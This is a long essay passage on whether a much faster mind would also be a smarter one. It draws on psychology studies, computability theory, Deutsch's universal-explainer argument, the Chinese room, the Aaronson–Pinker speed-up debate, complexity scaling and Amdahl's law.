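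Schirner and colleagues compared times on each puzzle separately, to rule out the possibility that high scorers took longer just because they got further. The puzzles get harder as the test goes on, and it stops after five wrong answers in a row. High scorers were quicker to reach the right answer on the first eight puzzles and slower on the remaining sixteen.

Some of this difference may come from guessing. The test offers five possible answers to each puzzle, and the comparison covers only correct answers. When a weak solver gets a very hard puzzle right, it is often by luck, and guessing is quick. A long solution time also doesn't show that someone thinks slowly, because a person who spends a minute on a puzzle may think quickly throughout but check more possibilities before choosing. The times do show that high scores on hard problems don't come from finishing first.

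To explain the pattern, Schirner and colleagues built a computer model of the brain for each of 650 participants. Each model had 379 regions, connected according to scans of that person's nerve fibres. They adjusted the balance between excitation and inhibition in the long-range connections until activity in the simulated regions rose and fell together as it did in the real brain. They then connected each model to a small circuit that chose between two options. Each option had its own group of simulated neurons. Evidence for an option excited its group and inhibited the other, so a group that got ahead tended to win.

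When the input to this circuit was poorly synchronised, one group often won before much evidence had come in, and the circuit made more mistakes. With better synchronised input, the race lasted longer and the right option won more often. Solving a hard puzzle requires solving smaller ones first. According to the researchers, a brain that decides too early does badly on such puzzles, though the same readiness to decide helps on simple speed tests.

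The models of people with higher puzzle scores tended to be slower and more accurate. For one pair of brain regions, puzzle scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the models' accuracy and 0.69 with their decision time. But these figures compare the averages of groups of participants, which hides most of the variation between individuals, and the link with accuracy was significant for only 19 of the 90 pairs of regions. In the participants' real brains, average synchrony between regions had a correlation of just 0.13 with solution time, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation, and practically none with g. The model therefore shows how a brain could trade speed for accuracy, but it explains very little of why one person scores higher than another.

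### Removing the time limit

If speed and level were the same thing, a time limit would lower everyone's score but leave people in the same order. Tatel and colleagues tested this indirectly by combining 142 studies, with 26,848 participants, of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles that some researchers treat as the model measure of reasoning ability. Some studies used the full test with generous time, and others used tight time limits or fewer puzzles.

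The conditions changed how closely the scores correlated with other abilities. The correlation with perceptual speed, the ability to do things like compare symbols quickly, differed by as much as 0.34, and the correlation with spatial visualisation by as much as 0.26. Differences that large would be hard to explain if the time limit had not changed the ranking. Lifting a limit therefore moves some people up and others down, though these figures do not show how many or how far. As Tatel and colleagues point out, runners also rank differently over 100 metres and 10,000 metres, although they try to run as fast as they can in both.

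A moderate time limit makes little difference to a vocabulary test, because people either know a word or they don't. But it can change how people work on reasoning problems. Someone who is running out of time may fill in the remaining answers at random, so the score depends partly on luck and on how well the person managed the time.

### From human differences to a much faster machine

People differ too little in speed for these correlations to predict what a thousandfold increase would do. In the Heidelberg study, the average reaction time with four possible keys was 477 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 83. Someone two standard deviations faster than average would take about 311 milliseconds, so they would be only about one and a half times as fast. Using the human correlation to estimate the intelligence of a machine that thinks 1,000 times faster would repeat the mistake of extending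 the IQ curve to 500.

Comparing people also doesn't show what a change in speed alone would do, because people differ in knowledge, strategy and brain organisation as well as speed. Even the nicotine experiment only approximated such a change, because a drug that speeds up some brain responses may have other effects.

Power tests, which give people ample time, come closer to the machine's situation because thinking faster about a fixed puzzle is equivalent to having more time, apart from tiredness and boredom. So if people fail a hard puzzle and more time would not help, a faster brain of the same kind would not help either. Such failures are the best human evidence that speed alone is not enough to solve some problems.

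But "ample time" in a psychology laboratory means minutes or hours. A mind running 1,000 times faster would do 1,000 hours of thinking, or 125 eight-hour working days, in one hour. No tester has kept anyone at a single puzzle for 1,000 hours. Thorndike and colleagues considered giving children ten hours to complete one sentence, in case one child in ten thousand failed for nine hours and succeeded in the tenth. They thought the experiment would be valuable, but that there were far more valuable uses for ten hours of a child's time.

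## Could an ordinary mind do anything a better one can, given enough time?

Psychologists can't test whether an ordinary mind could match a better one if it had a thousand years to work on a problem, but the theory of computation seems to offer an answer. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have known that some very simple machines can do anything an ordinary computer can, given enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues that people are universal in a similar way, so an alien or machine could out-think them only by being faster or having more memory.

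### Computing by rote

When Alan Turing wrote about computation in 1936, "computers" were people who did long calculations by following rules. Businesses, governments and research institutes employed thousands of them. Logicians call a procedure an effective method if it has a finite number of exact instructions, reaches its result in a finite number of steps, and can be carried out by a person with only paper and a pencil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, it must also require "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" from that person.

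Turing reduced this work to an imaginary machine that reads a paper tape one square at a time. A fixed table of rules determines what it writes on the square, which way it moves and which rule it uses next. To add one to a binary number, for example, the machine starts at the last digit and needs only two rules. If the digit is 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If the digit is 0 or the square is blank, it writes 1 and stops. These rules turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve) by changing the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1. Someone who had never heard of binary numbers could follow the rules and get the same result.

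Each table of rules makes a different machine, but Turing found one table that lets a machine imitate any other Turing machine. It reads a description of the other machine from its tape and imitates it step by step. Phones and laptops are universal computers of this kind, apart from their limited memory, so they can run programs that nobody had thought of when they were built.

Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proposed what is now called the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Logicians accept it partly because very different definitions of mechanical calculation have all turned out to cover the same set of functions. Conversely, a person with enough paper can carry out any Turing machine's program by following its rules. In principle, then, an ordinary person can work through any program that runs on a digital computer,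 even one far more intelligent than anyone alive.

The thesis doesn't cover every imaginable machine. An accelerating Turing machine would do each step in half the time of the previous one. If the first step took a second, it would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. It could then find out whether any given program would ever stop, which no Turing machine can do for every program. Nobody knows how to build one. Its new ability would come from speed that grew without limit, and a fixed speed-up, however large, would not give a machine any new ability.

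### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch makes his case in his 2011 book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and in a 2022 podcast interview, Patel's *David Deutsch*. He starts with hardware. A brain can run any program, he says, unless the program needs more time or memory than the brain has. Another mind's hardware could therefore be better than ours only in speed or memory. Whoever built such a mind would also have invented the technology to give people the same speed and memory.

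Deutsch argues that even if love or mathematical insight depended on a special organ in the brain, a surgeon could give anyone born without it a device that did the same job. He reasons that the organ could affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so the device would need only to compute the right signals and adjust the right chemicals.

He then turns to software and asks whether some ideas would remain beyond people no matter what hardware they added. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some would. His *In the beginning* (Rees, 2010) raises the possibility that some scientific mysteries will baffle us forever. Rees has often compared us with other primates. A chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory, and we may likewise be unable to understand parts of reality.

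In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch answers Rees with a dilemma. If our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no computer could supply, part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural. He writes that people willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain need never have given up the myth of Persephone, in which the goddess's yearly stay in the underworld brings winter.

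Deutsch concludes that people are "universal explainers", who can create any explanation that anyone can. A truly intelligent machine would be one too, and he would count it as a person. It might think much faster than we do, but we could in principle have any idea that it could.

### Twenty poodles

The hardware part of this argument also works for dogs, as Bostrom (1997) showed in *Genius dogs*, a message to a mailing list. He asked whether a human brain or a dog's would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough, and then gave a recipe that used twenty poodles.

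A trainer spends a few months teaching the poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine. Coloured lights give them the input, and they answer by pushing with a paw. Engineers then copy their brains into a gigantic computer, where the simulated dogs run up and down a simulated tape. The tape also holds their instructions, so they have nothing to remember. Dogs get bored and make mistakes, but not all at the same moment, so the majority decides each step and any dog that disagrees gets a simulated electric shock. The program on the tape is either a general recipe for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius's brain. By following it, the dogs together perform feats of genius.

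If each poodle had two responses to choose from and independently picked the wrong one a tenth of the time, the majority vote would be wrong about once in 1.4 million steps. Simulating a brain would take far more steps than that, but with a hundred poodles the majority would be wrong about once in 10^24 steps. Engineers can therefore add hardware to increase reliability, much as they do to increase speed and memory.

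Finney (1997), another member of the list, objected in *Re: Genius dogs* that Bostrom had assumed a superintelligent program already existed, when the interesting question was how difficult it would be to create one. Finney added that such a program would run much better on a computer than on a pack of dogs, and that the dogs would only produce a superintelligence, not be one. Yudkowsky (1997) replied that the program is what is intelligent, whether a human, a dog or a robot carries out the steps. Sandberg (1997) compared the dogs to neurons, which are not intelligent either, and added that an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia.

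Bostrom (1997) agreed the next day that only the whole system would be superintelligent. Its speed comes from the poodles and its intelligence from the program. Replacing the poodles with transistors would leave the answers the same, but if the engineers replaced the genius's program with the two rules for adding one, the system would only add one, however fast the poodles ran.

Bostrom still believed that an ordinary person, sped up a millionfold, would be a superintelligence if first taught a "universal intelligence algorithm". He thought that such an algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope and that a smart person might discover one in a few months or even an afternoon, though it would be too inefficient to be useful. Even if he was right, someone who never learned the algorithm would only think faster. Finney doubted that an average person would ever arrive at general relativity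 through speed alone, and proposed giving average people unlimited time on hard problems from Mensa tests.

### Following a program without understanding it

In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. None of them needed to know Portuguese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists the story among the forerunners of the philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment.

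Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the book, he sends back good answers, though he understands no Chinese and doesn't know that the symbols are answers. Searle concluded that a computer could not understand Chinese just by following the same instructions, because it would have nothing that he lacked.

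The usual reply is that Searle is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, book and notes does understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Some philosophers respond that his head would then contain two minds, since if someone asked him in Chinese what he'd had for breakfast, the answer would not come from Searle's own memories.

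Searle and most of his critics agree that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, though philosophers still disagree about whether anything in the room does. If the book contained the program of a machine with an IQ of 500, the man would hand out brilliant answers without understanding them. He would carry out every step of a better mind's thinking, but he could not use any of its conclusions or notice if one was absurd.

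Deutsch could accept all this, because putting a program into someone's brain is different from handing them a book of instructions. He guesses that even an ape could have a human intellect if its neurons were changed in enough detail to transfer the program of a human mind. But he describes the result as a person inside deficient brain hardware. The ape would not have come to understand anything, because a human mind would have taken its place. Installing a superintelligence's program in an ordinary person's brain might likewise replace that person instead of making them the superintelligence's equal.

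### From computing to explaining

In Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, one of Deutsch's followers derives the claim that humans are universal explainers directly from the Church–Turing thesis. But the thesis concerns methods that require no insight or ingenuity, and the dispute is about whether human insight and ingenuity could reach every explanation. In 1985 Deutsch proposed a broader principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a completely different claim from Turing's. If Deutsch's principle is true, a computer could simulate someone who understood a difficult theory, but it would not follow that everyone else could learn to understand the theory.

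Universality in computation is also very common. Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* observes that if only "computation in general" mattered, there would be little to say about bigger brains, because systems become equivalent beyond some low threshold. Any laptop is past that threshold, but it can't produce explanations without the right program. Deutsch doesn't dispute this. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that he discussed the matter in public with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Altman asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had found the answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch said this would convince him that the model was a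 general intelligence. The hardware running such a model would be no more universal than a laptop.

The claim that people can explain anything therefore needs more support than the charge that denying it appeals to the supernatural. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees, but there is nothing supernatural about it. A law of nature that only a better mind could grasp would also be natural, and it would have an explanation, though we couldn't follow it. Deutsch would reply that chimpanzees create no explanations at all, whereas people have crossed a threshold that puts every explanation within reach. But he and Rees disagree about whether that threshold exists and whether people have crossed it.

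Deutsch gave Patel a better argument, which is that anyone who says something is impossible should be able to explain why. Calling the hope of understanding everything arrogant isn't enough. Mathematicians have proved that some questions are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers them correctly in every case, but Rees has no such proof about human understanding. Deutsch said that even if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could write it as f(x) and study its properties, though they could not always calculate its value.

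This demand is fair, but it applies to Deutsch too. Nobody can yet explain how people create explanations, so nobody can show that the process has no gaps. Deutsch concedes that no experiment could prove his view wrong. If some idea were beyond all human minds, no critic could produce it as a counterexample.

Rees accepts that any process is computable in principle, but says that computing something is not the same as grasping it. His example, in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), is the Mandelbrot set. To test whether a point c on the plane belongs to the set, a computer starts from zero and repeatedly squares the result and adds c. The point belongs if the results don't grow without limit. People who know some geometry can picture a circle from its equation, but nobody could picture the Mandelbrot set's endless detail from this short rule. But the example helps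 Deutsch as much as Rees, because a computer can draw the set and then anyone can look at it.

Rees and Deutsch disagree less than they seem to. Rees, in *What are the limits of human understanding*, suggests that some truths may be too complex for "unaided human brains", and that post-humans or intelligent machines might get further, while Deutsch is talking about people with all the aids they could ever build. Rees also marvels that brains which evolved to cope with life on the African savanna can make sense of atoms and the cosmos. That is probably the best evidence for Deutsch, since it shows an ability that clearly extends far beyond the problems that shaped it. But making sense of atoms and the cosmos took generations of scientists, some of them exceptional, so it doesn't show what one ordinary mind could have done in the same time.

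### Finite lives and memories

Given unlimited time, monkeys hitting random keys would type the complete works of Shakespeare and every correct scientific theory. So if unlimited time is enough to make an ordinary mind the equal of a genius, it is enough to make a monkey at a typewriter the equal of one too. Yet Rees estimates that even if monkeys had covered every planet in our galaxy and typed since the first planets formed, they would have produced a sonnet at best.

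Running a better mind's program by hand is not much more practical. A small language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) does roughly 14 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. Someone who did one every ten seconds without sleeping would need about 4,400 years.

Memory can matter even when time is unlimited. *Are human brains universal*, a forum post, defends the intuition that other minds could be more efficient than ours but not more powerful in the sense that a Turing machine is more powerful than a finite-state automaton. Like any real brain, the automaton has finite memory. It cannot always tell whether every opening bracket in a long row has a partner, because the number of open brackets may become too large for it to store. A Turing machine can write that number on its tape. The tape is only extra memory, so a difference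 in the amount of memory can become a difference in what a machine can do.

Forgetting can set a ceiling of the same sort. Suppose a student learns 10,000 facts a year and forgets 5 per cent of what she knows. Her knowledge stops growing when she forgets as much as she learns:

10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000 facts

If she needs to have 300,000 facts in mind to understand some theory, another thousand years of study will not let her understand it, and neither will a faster brain if she also forgets faster. A library could store the rest, but she would have to suspect that a fact mattered before she looked it up.

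Deutsch accepts that such limits exist. He notes that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve, and that no computer could simulate the whole universe. He sets limits of time and memory aside because universality is visible only without them. That makes sense in the theory of computation, but the question of what a machine could do that people cannot is largely about those limits.

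### Differences between people

Patel's main objection, made in a January 2022 essay, was that the idea of universal explainers "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". In the interview, he said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans had scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which meant they could not do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing.

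Deutsch replied that brain damage could explain a few such cases, but not nearly a quarter of the population. He said the others lacked software, which they could acquire if they wanted it enough to learn it. Some of his own relatives had been forced to emigrate and had quickly learned languages they never wanted to speak. People who think in terms of pride and fear instead of logic, he said, would have to learn much of a culture as well as a language.

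Patel then said that the IQs of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days, and that a difference in hardware would explain this well. Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. If adults respond unconsciously to some aspect of a child's appearance, identical twins would get similar treatment even in different homes. This is possible, but an unknown trait could explain away almost any correlation, so the suggestion hardly meets the standard that Deutsch sets for Rees.

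Still, the twins' scores reflect what people achieve in ordinary lives, not what they could achieve with unlimited time and teaching. Deutsch also points out that software can be genetic and still be changeable. Genes could therefore have a large effect on IQ even if everyone could eventually understand the same things.

Patel also objected that creativity might come in degrees. A cat may climb onto a counter and jump at a door handle, as if testing a theory, though it has never seen a cat or a person try to open a door that way. If cats have a little creativity, people might have a larger but still limited amount. Deutsch attributed such feats to very sophisticated inherited programs, which would lead another animal to do the same in the same circumstances. He said that a dog caught in a bush just shakes itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of making matters worse for a moment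 to escape.

Deutsch's defence of universality makes it harder to argue that a better mind would only be a faster one. He attributes the differences between people to what they know, what they want and how they think, and hardly at all to speed. On his account, someone who cannot read a driving licence would not become a physicist by thinking a thousand times faster. They would have to learn new ways of thinking, and people trying to keep up with a superintelligence might have to do the same.

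### Extending the human mind

Deutsch argues that machines would have no lasting advantage, because people could extend their own minds with the same technology. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily. But if surgeons could add as much speed and memory as they liked, and the extended people also learned whatever the machines knew, those people would have thoughts that nobody has today. People and machines could therefore have the same range in principle, as Deutsch says, and still both be far beyond present-day humans.

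In principle, a person with unlimited paper and patience could therefore carry out every step a superintelligent machine takes, and in that sense the machine would only do what people do, faster. It is not known whether people could also understand everything the machine understood. Deutsch has given reasons for optimism but no proof. In practice, the machine would do things people could not, because people as they are would have neither its program nor the time to run it by hand.

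Deutsch's argument also counts against the doubt that a machine could determine what intelligence means. If people and intelligent machines can think all the same thoughts, a machine could use any reasoning that people could use to settle the word's meaning. Someone who relies on Deutsch to deny that machines could surpass us in kind, but still doubts that they could settle the meaning, would have to identify a contribution other than reasoning that only humans can make.

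## How much would thinking a thousand times faster achieve?

No machine will have unlimited time, so it matters how much a large but finite speed-up would achieve. In June 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker debated a thousandfold speed-up on Aaronson's blog. Aaronson thought that Einstein's mind, running a thousand times faster, would clearly be a superintelligence. Pinker thought the extra speed would achieve far less than one might expect from that number.

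### The sped-up Einstein

Pinker had dismissed "general intelligence" as a meaningless concept. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, admitted he had no principled definition of it, but offered an example he thought almost anyone would accept: a program that says whatever Einstein would have said in any situation, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The real Einstein took ten years to get from the first theory to the second, which is under four days at that speed. After a year, the program would have had all the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his best.

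A program could think like Einstein, only faster, by simulating his brain neuron by neuron, so anyone who believes that thinking is a kind of computation has to accept that such a program is possible in principle. Aaronson also imagined sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, each able to work with thousands of copies of itself. He expected them to leave the original humans with little to do except understand and carry out their ideas.

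People who say that a machine would only do what humans do, faster, could agree with all of this. Aaronson's example assumes they are right, and the machines in it still far outperform us.

Pinker's first objection was that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein resisted quantum mechanics, and in the early 1950s he said that only a world government could stop humanity from destroying itself. Pinker doubted that anyone would call a machine superintelligent for making such pronouncements in seconds instead of years. Mateus Araújo, one of the blog's readers, replied that a superintelligence doesn't have to be right about everything, and that discovering relativity in a couple of hours would be enough for him. That seems fair, but Pinker is right that extra speed does not correct a mistake the thinker would never have noticed.

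The computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined speeding up one of the scientists who still rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution in 1910. He expected that such a scientist, thinking a thousand times faster, would have produced thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthrough. Davis accepted that a sped-up Einstein would have finished general relativity within a week, but thought nobody could be confident about how much more he would have achieved.

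Aaronson had already conceded that Einstein might not have achieved much more with a thousand years at his peak, though he called this a radical position rather than a reasonable default. Einstein's later life partly supports Davis, since Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. But he was past his peak by then, and one career is too little evidence to show the limit of what he could have achieved.

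### Constant factors and exponential growth

Pinker's second objection was that the number of possible scientific theories must grow exponentially as the theories get more complex, so a search a thousand times faster would hardly be any closer to finding the right one.

Suppose that a problem of size n takes C(n) steps, and that a thinker can just manage size n in a day. A thinker who is s times faster can manage a larger size m in the same day, where

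C(m) = s × C(n)

If the cost grows in proportion to n, then m = s × n, so a thousandfold speed-up makes problems 1,000 times larger manageable. If it grows with the cube of n, then m is n times the cube root of s, which is only 10 times larger. If the cost doubles with each added unit, then m = n + log₂ s, and since 2^10 is 1,024, the faster thinker gains just 10 units. For someone who starts at size 40, the results are:

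| Cost of a problem of size n | Normal speed | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 40 | 40,000 | 40 million |
| n³ | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 2^n | 40 | 50 | 60 |

Another reader, John Lawrence Aspden, objected that a thousandfold speed-up is not a rounding error, because the search finishes in a thousandth of the time. He is right about any one search. But if theories were strings of letters, a scientist trying them one by one could search strings only about two letters longer after a thousandfold speed-up, because adding two letters multiplies the number of strings by 26 × 26 = 676.

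Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He admits that the rule has silly exceptions, such as a method that takes n^10000 steps, which counts as efficient though nobody could use it.

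*Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard* (2010) comes close to proving Pinker's claim that the search for theories is exponential, which he left unproved. It concerns a scientist who has measurements of a system and wants the equations that govern how the system changes. For systems in general, this problem is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. More data would not make it easier. No efficient method will work for all systems unless P = NP, which would mean that solutions that can be checked efficiently can also be found efficiently. Nearly all experts believe that P and NP are different. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), AI models proved an algebraic version of that belief in November 2026, but the original question is still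 open.

The same paper adds that the systems scientists meet in practice seem to be much easier than the general case. Gwern argues more broadly in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while people often need neither an exact answer nor a method that handles the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is very hard, yet by 2007 programmers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Gwern also argues that small gains can be worth a lot, as when a shipping company with thin profit margins cuts its costs by 1 or 2 per cent. Someone who can solve a problem of size 50 may therefore take all the business from someone who can only solve one of size 40.

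In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) proposes reasoning about AI's limits from computational hardness, because "intelligence" has no technical definition. Gwern's examples show why this is difficult in practice. A hardness proof applies to a precisely defined problem, and nobody has defined "doing physics" precisely enough for such a proof.

Aaronson replied that Pinker had changed the example. The simulated Einstein would have the real Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before anyone sped him up, so he would not search all possible theories. Aaronson could have imagined a mind with better shortcuts than Einstein's, but he did not want to assume anything that might be impossible.

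This answers the objection for relativity, since Einstein's shortcuts were good enough to find it, but they may not be good enough for whatever comes next. Aaronson's reply is also consistent with Pinker's point that progress takes quality and not just speed, because it depends on searching the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be. Aaronson gets the quality by copying Einstein, then adds the speed.

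### Better methods

A good enough method can beat any speed-up. Suppose a slow computer solves a problem of size n in n³ steps, while a computer a thousand times faster uses a method that takes 2^n steps. The fast computer finishes first only up to size 23, and at size 60 it takes about 5 billion times as long as the slow one. Making it a million times faster than the slow one would only let it finish first up to size 35, and however large the speed-up, there is always some size beyond which the slow computer finishes first.

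Aaronson gives the example of a program that has to put 20 pigeons into 19 holes with no more than one pigeon in each. Trying all 19^20 arrangements would take over a billion years at a billion arrangements per second. A thousandfold speed-up reduces this to about a million years, but adding two pigeons and two holes more than cancels the gain. The better method is to count the pigeons and the holes, which immediately shows that no arrangement will work. When Aaronson was writing, standard programs for logic problems still kept trying possibilities, and mathematicians had proved that large classes of methods need exponentially many steps to reach the same conclusion.

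AI systems now find better methods themselves. Root.cz reports that OpenAI published a method in November 2026 for multiplying two square grids of numbers with n rows in about n^2.25 steps. The method taught in schools takes about n³. For grids with 10,000 rows, the ratio is 10,000^0.75, or 1,000, so on paper the new method would save as much time as a computer a thousand times faster. For grids with 100 million rows, the ratio is a million. These figures ignore the overhead of each method, and the practical gain will depend on how well programmers can adapt the new one to real hardware.

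In October, AI had also found a faster method for 3-SAT, a hard problem about whether all the conditions in a list can be true together. Many researchers had assumed that the work must multiply by some fixed factor greater than one with each step up in size. According to Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough*, the work still grows enormously with the new method, but much more slowly than that. Such a change also makes extra speed more useful. If, for example, the work grew as 2^√n instead of 2^n, where n is the problem's size, a thousandfold speed-up would raise the size solvable in the same time from 100 to 400 instead of 110.

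Whether finding a better method counts as speed or as quality depends partly on whether one looks at the process or only at the answers. A speed-up in the strict sense runs the same process a fixed number of times faster, and no fixed number turns 2^n steps into n³. A thinker with the better method can therefore solve problems that no feasible speed-up would let the other solve, which makes it the better thinker by the test used for Karl and Ruth. Someone who only times the answers would just see the same answers arriving sooner, as in Hutter's puzzle about two programs with identical output.

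Finding new methods also takes thought, though, so a faster thinker can find them sooner. If Karl would have noticed the point about the pigeons after 30 years, a thousandfold speed-up would let him notice it after 11 days, and from then on he would be better at such problems. If he would never have thought of counting, the extra speed would only let him try more arrangements.

### The giant lookup table

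Some philosophers think that efficiency is part of what "intelligent" means. Their argument uses an imaginary table that lists every possible conversation up to some length, along with the reply a particular person would give next. A computer with this table could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Aaronson allows for conversations of up to 10^20 bits, far more than a judge would need. The table would be finite but too large to build. Even a table of every string of 56 letters and spaces would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

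Aaronson uses the table against the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that no computer could match human mathematical understanding. Because the table would pass the test, Penrose can't claim that no program could. He would have to claim that every program that passes needs an impossible amount of time or memory, and Aaronson sees little hope of anyone proving that soon.

Earlier writers, including the philosopher Ned Block, discussed efficiency in connection with Searle's Chinese room. They argued that a computer that merely looked up its replies in a table would not seem intelligent, even if its conversation were perfect. But a program small enough to exist couldn't store all those replies, so it would have to work them out. To explain how it did so, we would have to suppose that it had concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument "extremely interesting" but is reluctant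 to endorse it, because it seems to make even consciousness depend on the difference between polynomial and exponential growth. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) adds that a person in Searle's position could not use such a table fast enough to satisfy the questioner.

Another possible reason the table seems unintelligent is that somebody else did the thinking when they filled it in. That is also a good explanation, and it doesn't involve efficiency. On either explanation, quick answers are not enough for intelligence, because the table needs only one step per reply and no reasoning program could use fewer.

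### Intelligence per operation

In an essay for the Foresight Institute, which promotes advanced technology, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall tried to measure a program's efficiency separately from its speed. He divided the program's IQ, which he assumed to include its speed, by the number of operations the program carries out per second, to get its intelligence per operation. In effect, Hall was asking how clever a program could become by rewriting itself if its hardware never got faster.

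Hall argues that there must be a limit to how much programmers can improve a program. A person simulating a mind by shuffling cards in Searle's room would be perhaps a quadrillion (10^15) times slower than a real mind. If programmers could improve the program without limit, they could eventually make up that difference, and the person shuffling cards would hold a conversation at normal speed or faster. Hall considers this clearly impossible.

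The measure has two problems. IQ has no true zero, so dividing it by anything gives an arbitrary result. A thinker's score also doesn't rise in proportion to speed. A thousandfold speed-up only doubles Karl's score on a one-hour test, so his score per operation falls by a factor of 500, although he uses the same method. Hall's number could compare two programs only at the same speed and on the same task.

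The argument for a limit is sounder, at least for one well-defined task at a time. OpenAI also proved that no method for multiplying large grids of numbers can improve on the exponent 2.25, so the limit for that task is now known. But human thinking may be nowhere near the limits on efficiency. Brains had to run on the energy in food and grow from a single cell, and evolution did not particularly select for the best possible method of doing physics.

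### Waiting for the world

Pinker's third objection was that scientists have to wait for evidence. Telescopes, particle accelerators and clinical trials take time to produce data, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Aaronson had allowed for this. His simulated Einstein can propose experiments to human physicists, but has to wait an excruciatingly long time for the results. A week-long experiment would feel to him like 19 years.

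A formula from computer engineering shows how much this matters. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest taking as long as before. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is now known as Amdahl's law. With s = 1,000, it gives:

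| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking that takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times faster | 1.1 times faster |
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 91 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times | 1,000 times |

If half the work is thinking, doing the thinking a thousand times faster only doubles the pace of the work, and any further speed-up adds almost nothing. The difference between a thousandfold and a millionfold speed-up matters much only when a project is almost entirely thinking.

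Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, calls the belief that intelligence alone could bring rapid progress "thinkism". In his Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the published science and thinking about it. The literature doesn't contain all the facts, and biologists can collect more only as fast as a cell's metabolism allows. Physicists who were a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

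Kelly argues that simulations help less than one might hope, because a model runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. Scientists then have to test the model against the real thing to find out whether the omission matters. Kelly still expects AI to speed up discovery considerably, but he rejects the idea of instant results.

### Fewer and better experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to an earlier version of Kelly's argument, points out that people have often had all the evidence or materials they needed and failed to use them. The Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight with people on board was in 1783. People had lenses for over two thousand years before anyone saw a cell through a microscope. Araújo argued similarly that special relativity needed only Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, which physicists had by 1862,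 so a superintelligence could have found it 43 years before Einstein did.

There was even some evidence for general relativity by 1862. Three years earlier, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had reported a shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not explain and Einstein's theory later did. But important clues are easy to pick out when you already know the answer. At the time, Mercury's orbit was one oddity among many, and most astronomers who worried about it suspected an undiscovered planet. A superintelligence might have thought of relativity and a dozen other theories that fitted the facts equally well. It would then have needed new observations to choose between them.

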